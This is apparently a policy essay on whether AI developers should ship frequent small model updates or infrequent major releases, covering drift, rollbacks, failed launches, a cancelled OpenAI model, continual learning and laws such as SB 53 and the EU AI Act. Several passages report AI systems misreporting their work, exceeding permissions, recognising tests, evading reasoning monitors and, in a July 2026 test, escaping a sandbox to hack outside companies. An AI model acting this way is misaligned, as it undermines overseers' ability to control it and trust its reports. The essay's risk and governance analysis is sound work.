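Customers can run such comparisons themselves if the provider keeps an old version available, but they have to trust that it really is the old version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine gave their versions dates or numbers, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents.

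Feng and colleagues concluded that automatic rules can't control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggested that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with quick automatic approvals in between. The developer of a language model that changes every few weeks would probably need full reviews much more often.

### Keeping some users on the old version

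A developer can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months while everyone else gets the updates. This A/B test of all the updates together measures their effects in real use, including ones that build up over many conversations, which a set of test questions would miss.

It also helps with rare harms, which can only be detected in very large groups. OpenAI put the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. To detect a rise of a tenth, to 0.077%, a developer would need about 2.4 million users in each group. Most developers could not run a test that large, but the largest companies could, since 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 5 million people.

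The users on the old version go without improvements, and withholding a fix for a serious safety problem from them would be hard to justify. But once they get the fix, they are not quite using the old version anymore. The developer also has to keep the old model running. If the developer limits these problems by moving the group to a recent version every six months, the comparison can reveal at most six months of drift.

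### Spacing changes out

If Anthropic had paused other changes to Claude Code until it resolved the complaints about reasoning effort, the bug that deleted reasoning could not have appeared before 7 April, and the March complaints would have had one fewer possible cause. But at six releases a week, Anthropic would have had to hold back about 30 releases, including fixes for other faults. Spacing out changes is more practical for the few that could affect the model's behaviour everywhere, such as a new default setting or a new line in the system prompt.

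A company can partly avoid the wait by assigning each change to users at random, independently of the others. Each change then reaches about half of all users, and the company can estimate its effect by comparing that half with the rest, even while the other changes are live. To find out whether two changes do harm only together, the company also has to compare combinations of changes, each of which has fewer users. This is manageable with three changes, which make eight combinations, but not with the 60 switches that OpenAI removed from Codex.

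## Do major releases, with their longer testing, go wrong less often?

The main argument for infrequent major releases is that they leave more time to test each one. This depends on companies using the extra time for testing, and on the extra tests finding the faults that matter. Big launches by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have still gone wrong.

### Three launches that went wrong

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4. In long conversations it insulted and threatened people, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot with the same codename, Sydney, since late 2020, though with earlier models. In November 2022, somebody complained on a Microsoft support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. Ten days after the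 launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, which largely stopped the outbursts. It began relaxing the limit four days later.

Google added image generation to its chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024. When users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, it drew some of them as Black or Asian. Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image generators, such as violent pictures, and to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where showing a range would be wrong. Google switched off pictures of people after three weeks and took about six months to start bringing them back, with a newer image model.

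OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after outside experts had spent thousands of hours trying to get harmful answers out of it. GPT-5 relied on a router, software that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons first. The router broke for part of the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Many users were angrier about losing GPT-4o than about the router, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers within days.

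These companies had tested too little for the problem or not at all, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. More weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped Google, whose tuning caused the fault. A longer trial with people who liked to chat for hours might have helped Microsoft.

The faults lasted about as long as those from small updates: less than a day for the router, 10 days for Bing and 21 for Gemini. Each company could act fairly quickly because it could limit, repair or switch off one part of the product without withdrawing the rest. Only Bing's fault came mainly from the behaviour of a new language model, so the three launches are weak evidence about new models in general.

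### How long testers get

OpenAI spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 but moved much faster with GPT-4o in May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had compressed its tests for severe risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. Its previous flagship, GPT-4 Turbo, had come out six months earlier, so a longer gap between releases had not led to longer testing.

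In April 2025, testers told the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for testing that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automation had made its tests faster. That is plausible for tests the company has run before, but automation helps less when testers need time to think of new ones.

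OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also used new training methods, so the delay doesn't explain all of the improvement. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, states how many days outside testers had.

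By autumn 2026, OpenAI was also giving smaller updates many of the tests it gave major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for an update of 7 October, has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), mental health, made-up facts and deceiving users. So does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same topics for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released on 26 October.

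Matching headings don't show that the tests were equally deep. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated the model separately. Still, automated tests are easy to repeat, so the gap in testing between small and large releases could be narrower than supporters of major releases assume.

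Developers can reuse their safeguards too. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Reusing safeguards saves time and is reasonable if the new model tends to fail in the same ways as the old one. If the new model has a new kind of fault, the developer could miss it in a small update just as easily as in a large one.

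### Pressure to launch on the promised date

Rare releases can make deadlines harder to move. If the next release is a year away, every team wants its work in this one, and some of that work arrives unfinished and late. By then the company has often announced a date, and customers and business partners have planned around it. Testing comes last, so delays leave less time for it. Mozilla compared its six-week Firefox releases to trains, because a feature that missed one could catch the next.

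Delaying a release also deprives users of more improvement when the current model is older. Suppose a serious fault takes 50 days to fix, and ability improves evenly through the year. During those 50 days, users have a model that is one month's progress behind the delayed one if the developer releases monthly, but a year's progress behind if it releases yearly. The yearly developer's users miss about twelve times as much improvement on each day of delay, so its managers will feel more pressure to launch without fixing the fault.

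A fast schedule doesn't remove the last-minute rush, however, as OpenAI's late changes to GPT-6.2 show. A developer that releases monthly also faces twelve deadlines a year. If its staff are always preparing for the next launch, they may never have time to build better tests.

Both kinds of developer can avoid some of this pressure by not announcing a release date until the tests are finished, though this is harder for a developer whose customers have waited a year.

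### The model OpenAI decided not to ship

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

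These faults are more serious in an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, than in a chatbot that only answers questions. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that an agent's user needs to know whether it kept to the task and whether its account of its work is reliable. An agent with both faults could do something its user didn't want and then leave it out of its report.

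Less than four weeks before the cancellation, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within authorised limits. It had also set traps to test whether its models would try to break into the surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a hard problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of those tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. The next version did worse at staying within its limits. A company can evidently lose a safety gain within one release, even when it has just made that gain a priority.

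This time the tests before launch worked. OpenAI was already measuring honesty and obedience to restrictions, so it could see that both had declined, whereas in April 2025 it had no launch test for sycophancy. It also acted on the results even though the model was more capable. The decision came only 25 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so for GPT-6.1 Astra, having the right test and being willing to act on the results seem to have mattered more than a long wait.

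OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation. The new model was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's safety report and noted that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and changed which high-risk requests they refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly fixed the problem.

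Leaving out known obstacles resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the dishonesty to a level it considered safe, or tolerated more of it the second time. An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell which.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, six more months of similar tests will mostly show the same good behaviour, which is a serious problem for anybody who relies on long testing before a rare launch.

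### Did quick releases make it easier to cancel one?

OpenAI had several other models to launch around the time it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the cancellation and GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later. According to Zeff, it planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

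If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, it would have been the newest version for 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. By dropping it, OpenAI therefore gave up a few weeks of sales and goodwill. A company that dropped its only release of the year would have given up far more, although it could instead have delayed the launch until it had fixed the faults, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

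There was still a commercial downside. When Terra came out, TMTPost's *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* quoted a user who complained that people needed something stronger than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and that nobody cared about a faster or cheaper model. *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Terra performed about as well as GPT-6.1 Sol at roughly half the price. But Terra did not meet the needs of customers who wanted the most capable model.

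The fast release schedule probably made the cancellation easier, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been launching models every few weeks, yet Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. If a fast schedule were enough to make cancelling easy, there should have been more cancellations.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test, and it had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. It also appears to have had no publicly promised October launch date to miss.

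A short wait between releases makes it easier to hold a model back, but it can also tempt a developer to release a bad one. A manager who expects another release in six weeks may approve a model with a known fault and plan to fix it next time.

### Why counting incidents can't settle the matter

A list of failures leaves out the releases that went well, so it can't show how often releases fail. Named models are easy to count because companies advertise them, but small updates often leave no public record, as with the faulty o4-mini update of June 2025. Claude Code is a partial exception, since Paixão and colleagues counted 494 releases of it. The three faults that Anthropic confirmed in spring 2026 would be about 0.6% of that number, but this is a minimum because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other faults there were.

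Even with complete records, the answer would depend on what the developer divides by. This table uses invented figures for a product with 100 million users.

| | Major releases | Small updates |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in a year | 4 | 100 |
| Known faults | 2 | 5 |
| Faults per release | 50% | 5% |
| Days each fault lasts | 5 | 2 |
| User-days affected | 1 billion | 1 billion |

In the table, each major release is ten times as likely as a small update to have a fault, but small updates cause two and a half times as many faults in total. Faults from the two affect the same number of user-days, where a user-day is one person using the product for one day. Either side of the argument could cite a true figure from the table to support its case.

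The figures for small updates are also more likely to be too low. Journalists and competitors examine every major launch, while few people look for faults in an unannounced update. Faults in the GPT-5 router and the GPT-5.2 thinking setting both gave some users less reasoning than they should have had. OpenAI acknowledged the router fault within a day, during a heavily publicised launch, but the fault in the thinking setting lasted 25 days. If the public heard about every fault in the table's major releases but only a quarter of those in its small updates, the true figures for small updates would be 20 faults and 4 billion user-days.

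There are too few major releases to estimate reliably how often they go wrong. Anthropic launched 19 models for general use between the start of 2025 and 9 November 2026. If each had a 15% chance of a serious fault, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 19 had one, so a perfect record would not rule out a fairly high failure rate.

The same companies ship both small updates and major releases, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to either. A company often changes the system prompt and the harness on the day it launches a model, as Anthropic did when it limited the length of Claude Code's replies. GPT-5's router failed during a major release, but an ordinary software update could have broken it in the same way. OpenAI also uses many of the same staff and tests for small updates and major releases. If both go wrong less often in the same year, the cause may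 be better testing rather than the release schedule.

Cancelled releases are also mostly missing from the record. After the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders can't distinguish a company that quietly drops ten bad updates a year from one that never produces any. Harm can also happen before a release. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so a count of faults per release would omit that incident.

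### What a fair comparison would need

A developer that wanted to compare the two methods could keep a log with the following entries:

- every change that reached users, including the harmless ones, with its date and the layer it affected
- the size of each change, measured for example by the share of test requests that the new version handles differently
- the number of user-days on each version
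- every fault, with its severity, its duration and the number of people it reached
- every change that the developer cancelled because of a test, and which test it was

The developer would also have to look equally hard for faults in every version. It could score a random sample of conversations from each version with the same tests and judges, instead of waiting for complaints. It could then report faults per update and affected user-days per million days of use. An outside auditor could check the log without publishing users' conversations.

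An experiment would be even better. A company could randomly assign half of its users to receive each change as soon as it was ready, and the other half to receive the same changes together every six months, after a longer test. Both halves would eventually get the same changes from the same engineers, so a difference in harm would come from the schedule, the longer testing, or both. To separate those two causes, the company would need a third group that received the changes every six months without the longer test.

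The experiment would have the same drawbacks as keeping some users on an old version for months. A six-month schedule would also give each slower group only two releases a year, so a single bad one could decide the result. The company would need to run the experiment for several years, or on several products, to learn how often such releases fail.

It would also measure only harm to the users themselves. If somebody in one group used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients harmed could belong to any group, or not use the product at all.

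## Does learning from deployment still work when a failure could be severe?

A developer that learns by trial and error must be able to recover from its errors. If an update makes a chatbot flatter people, the developer can restore the old version and build a better test. If a new model helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers, the developer also learns something, but patients may have died by then. People who raise this objection accept that real use exposes faults, but they doubt that anyone should discover the worst ones that way.

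OpenAI's policy of practising on weaker models first is partly an answer to this worry. The policy can work if milder failures with the same cause come before the severe ones, which is more likely when each model closely resembles the last.

Without such warnings, a long run of harmless releases is weak evidence. Statisticians use a simple rule for events that haven't happened yet:

> highest plausible risk per release ≈ 3 ÷ number of releases without a disaster

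"Highest plausible" means the top of a 95% confidence range. To show from experience alone that the risk of a disaster is below one in a thousand per release, a developer would need about 3,000 releases without one. At Claude Code's pace of about six releases a week, that would take nearly ten years, and by then the early releases would be poor evidence about the later ones.

### What a rollback can undo

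| Harm | Example | Effect of restoring the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when the fault stops | A model reasons for less time than the user asked | Ends the harm, and the user can repeat the task |
| Outlasts the fault | A person in a crisis follows dangerous advice | Protects other people but doesn't repair the injury |
| Is out of the developer's reach | Thieves copy the weights, or a model has already explained how to carry out an attack | None, because other people keep what they have |

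Small updates did well in the earlier arithmetic because the developer could undo them in 2 days instead of 11. That advantage shrinks when the harm continues after the fault is fixed, and disappears when the developer can't do anything about the harm. In a harmless example from 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models published a faster way to train a small language model without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it. Six successive records in a public competition, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cite the withdrawn result.

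A staged rollout also protects less well against severe harm. Suppose a new model, if released to everyone, would help with 20 serious attacks before the developer noticed and withdrew it. Giving it to a random 5% of users cuts the expected number of attacks to one, but leaves about a 63% chance of at least one. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer would have to start with about 0.05% of users. It would do better to choose people it has reason to trust, since a random sample can include attackers.

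### OpenAI's trial of a long-running model

OpenAI reported on a trial of this kind in July 2026. It had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions in ways OpenAI's tests had not covered.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to do this better. Its older safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved, so the company built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

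To check the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged every action they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI published no figures for the replay. The replay used situations like those that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is better evidence that the old faults won't return than that new ones won't appear. OpenAI has also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment is a small update, and one that goes too far could let a dangerous action through.

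OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The trial supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss, but it doesn't support frequent public updates, because OpenAI found these faults without releasing the model to the public. The company also had to interrupt access in order to learn from them. A developer that released one model a year could run the same kind of trial before each launch.

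Restricted trials can't replace public use, though. OpenAI's staff were well placed to notice a model exceeding its permissions, but they would not have tried to sell dubious medical products with it, as some of GPT-3's early users did. Employees are also a poor sample of the people a flattering chatbot might harm. Developers have to learn about many kinds of misuse and emotional harm from public use, preferably while the possible damage is small.

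### Harm from a test inside the company

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't always contain the damage either. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The agents had been working together for months without OpenAI's employees knowing.

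OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. In later tests, the company found that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the incident. An internal trial exposes fewer people to a model than a public release does, but the model may be more dangerous during the trial because its developer has removed some protections.

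OpenAI had been monitoring the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. Under its new rules, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. This could reduce the time to notice and stop a fault from days to about an hour, if the monitor detects the fault. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

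### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI said it slowed down that August because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Forlini reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and that it continued working on products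 for customers.

The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, and Astra went on sale on 3 September. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, after learning that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. The company expected to need more pauses as AI develops, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

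The August pause was consistent with what OpenAI had written before. In 2023 OpenAI said AI developers might need to slow down at critical moments, and called for public standards on when to stop a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if abilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

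The pause is also some evidence against an old criticism. In 2023, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI's promises of future caution to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI did accept costs and delays when a model neared the threshold it had set. But the main delays lasted weeks, and the company began rewriting the framework just as a model was reaching its highest threshold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI says the new version will extend the old safeguards, but it could also weaken them, so outsiders will need to compare the two versions.

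OpenAI changed its view of when the learning should happen. In 2025 it emphasised using public deployment of the current system to learn how to make the next one safe. By August 2026 it was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, before the model's public release. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

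This partly reverses the burden of proof that worried Brundage in 2025. OpenAI now says that evidence of safety should come first for its most powerful training runs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". He added that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it.

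OpenAI still deploys its models iteratively, but its new policy puts checks between the steps that can stop the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes protections for three successive stages: research in isolated environments, monitored use inside the company, and public release. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that at least some of these checks are enforced.

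Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. The companies may have faced different risks, so OpenAI's decision to pause doesn't prove that Anthropic should have done the same.

### Does holding a model back make the next step larger?

Delaying a release also has risks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that developers shouldn't delay the public release of a model unless they also slow its development and their own use of it. Otherwise their internal models keep improving while the public sees only older ones. Governments and outside researchers then have less time to understand the newest abilities, and a few people inside the company have more power than everybody else.

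The essay's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later. The essay's author thinks that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

The argument is strongest for models that can do AI research. If such a model has harmful goals and helps build its successor, it may pass those goals on. A safety check just before the successor's public release could then come too late, because the successor might be able to hide its goals or escape. The author would therefore prefer companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra before wider internal use addresses the same danger without a public release, but the public learns nothing from it about what the model can do.

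A delay causes a jump in ability only if the developer skips models when it resumes releasing them. Suppose its newest model gains one unit of ability each month, and it normally releases each month's model immediately. If it releases nothing for four months and then launches its newest model, users get a four-unit jump. If it instead releases every model four months late, users still get one-unit steps, but they are always four units behind the developer's staff. If progress became twice as fast, that gap would grow to eight units. The developer can narrow the gap only by shortening the delay or slowing development.

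In August OpenAI slowed some of its development as well as the release, which is closer to what the essay recommends than delaying only the launch. When it released Astra in September, it didn't give everyone the model's full hacking ability. Most people got the improvements in other kinds of work, while a small group of testers got access for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow. Splitting the release this way makes the public step smaller for the one ability that could do severe damage.

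Supporters of restricted access argue that a delay also gives defenders a head start. Brockman calls this the "defenders window", a limited period in which defenders can use new models to repair important systems before attackers have equally good models. In one test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. A delay only postpones the danger unless defenders use it to fix such flaws before attackers have a similar model.

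Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack in July, but the models refused to help, so the company switched to an open Chinese model. A developer that limits a dangerous ability therefore needs a quick way to give people under attack access to it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes much of the case for restriction. It says that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably bad in the long term. It also says that perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing early is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train copies on its answers. The author is "far from confident" that rules delaying releases do more harm than good.

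The argument about jumps applies mainly to new levels of ability. If a company delays a small change to a chatbot's tone by two weeks, there is no important gap between its internal model and the public one. When a model might cause severe harm, defenders' readiness matters as well as the size of the next step. A developer that releases in small steps just to avoid a jump could still give attackers a tool before anyone has a defence against it.

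### Models that learn while people use them

Developers normally train a model, fix its weights, test it and then release it. The weights stay the same while people use that version. Even if an app remembers earlier conversations, it does so by giving the model those memories as text. In *continual learning*, the weights themselves change in response to the model's users. This is the extreme case of frequent small updates, because the model keeps changing in tiny steps and there is no fixed version to test.

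The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever people accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software and has limited knowledge of how to exploit security flaws. Over six months, it learns about such flaws from legitimate discussions with security researchers. It also learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so it refuses less often. The original safety report no longer describes the assistant, even though nobody has attacked it or approved a riskier version.

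Companies have good reasons to want a model that learns continually. It could learn about new software as it appears and stop repeating mistakes that users have corrected many times. But the weights that hold its knowledge also hold its safety training, and neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for the most advanced models.

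Research on ordinary retraining suggests that the danger is real. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o malicious, and a popular model's users could send that many in minutes, though most of those would be harmless, while the experiment used only harmful ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models make more mistakes is closer to what might happen by accident, since users may well reward warmth without noticing the mistakes.

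A developer could save a copy of the weights every day and return to one of them after a fault, but the model would lose everything it had learned since then, including anything useful. If a fault went unnoticed for 34 days, which is how long Anthropic's reduction in reasoning effort lasted, the model would lose 34 days of learning. Removing only the harmful part would be better for users, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. So even though a model that learns continually has the smallest possible updates, rolling it back is as disruptive as rolling back a large release.

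One proposed safeguard is a *drift bound*, a limit on how far the model may move from the version that passed its tests before someone must retest it. Suppose the model initially refuses 90% of a set of dangerous requests, and the developer allows that figure to fall by no more than 2 percentage points. If learning lowers it by 0.1 points a day, the model reaches the limit in 20 days. To detect a 2-point fall reliably, the developer would need about 3,900 test conversations with each version, by the formula used earlier for drift. The developer would also have to keep comparing new versions with the original, because small losses could otherwise add up, as they do in bio-creep.

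Testing a model that learns is also difficult because it may learn from the tests. It could come to recognise them and behave more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. The developer can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. The results then describe the model as it was when it was copied, so the developer would have to finish the tests before the original changed much.

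The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking the model's internal workings, for instance whether the patterns that make it refuse dangerous requests are intact. Such checks might detect damage before the model's answers change. The experiments that prevented broad misbehaviour by blocking a few internal patterns are somewhat encouraging, but those researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. Developers don't yet have mature methods for tracking a model's internal workings while its weights are changing.

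The simplest precaution is to let a separate copy of the model learn, then freeze its weights and test it before releasing it to users. Users would wait longer for improvements, perhaps a day or a month, but the developer would have a fixed version to examine and restore. The wait is worth it for a model that could learn to carry out severe attacks, because testing after release can't undo an attack someone has already made with it.

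## Do frequent updates make developers harder to hold to account?

Holding a developer responsible for a harm depends partly on knowing which version of the model was involved. Developers usually publish the system card, their fullest account of a model's risks, on the day they launch the model. Every later change to the model makes the card a little less accurate.

### How a safety report goes out of date

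Suppose a developer launches a model in January and reports in its system card that the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. The developer rewrites the system prompt in February, adds a round of post-training in March and gives the model a new tool in April. The 95% figure now describes a version that nobody uses. A researcher who measures 88% in April can't tell whether the developer's test was flawed or the model has changed. To find out, she would have to repeat her test on the January version, which is no longer available.

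Researchers could compare GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions only because OpenAI kept both available. Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results two months apart from models that were both named GPT-5, and they couldn't go back to the earlier one to find out why.

Developers have begun to fill this gap. OpenAI published an addendum when it retrained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, and full safety reports for two smaller releases in October 2026. Changes to a model's style or reasoning time still get a short note at most.

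### Tracing a harm to a version

Adam Raine was already talking to ChatGPT about suicide when OpenAI released the late-March version of GPT-4o, and he continued until his death on 11 April 2025, so he probably used at least two versions. He could not have used the version OpenAI later withdrew, because its rollout began on 24 April. The dates don't show which version wrote a particular reply in late March.

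Dates are even less useful during a staged rollout or an A/B test, when two people can have different versions on the same day. The system prompt, the harness and the user's settings can also differ. To reconstruct what happened, a developer would need a record of all of these for each reply, along with the user's test group. Users can't normally see most of this, so in a lawsuit they would have to get it from the company they are suing.

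The version of a model that the plaintiff used can matter in court because it affects whether the fault could have caused the harm, and what the developer knew about the model at the time. In many US states, someone who claims that a product was badly designed also has to show that a safer design was feasible, and an earlier version without the fault would be good evidence of that. But a developer can also use versions in its defence, for example by arguing that a fault lasted four days and that the plaintiff was using a different version.

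Plaintiffs can avoid part of this problem by arguing that every version had the same defect. The lawsuits described earlier mostly take this approach and challenge GPT-4o as a whole, so they are unlikely to establish how a court would handle a short-lived fault in a single update.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of this size or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic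 risk in the report.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its own safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. This lets companies adapt the rule to their technology, but it also lets them decide when their own duty to report begins.

The count of computing operations includes later training, so frequent updates can make a model subject to the law. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 10²⁴ for each update, the eleventh update would take the model over the threshold.

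SB 53 covers only some kinds of harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A chatbot's flattery can harm many people without meeting this definition. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 350,000 people, but any harm from the chatbot would occur in separate conversations rather than in a single incident.

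SB 53 can require more public disclosure when a developer changes its safety framework than when it changes its model. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to give public notice of a model change that it considers insubstantial.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have to keep their technical documentation up to date throughout a model's life. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer also has to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

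Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the European Commission counts a model as the same model after its developer updates it, however large the update. An outside company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. If OpenAI built several named versions on one pre-training run, the Commission could therefore treat them all as one model. Keeping an old name doesn't free a developer from its duties, but the original release date might give it more time to comply. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so on this reading OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply, even for an update made in 2026. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and a court could disagree.

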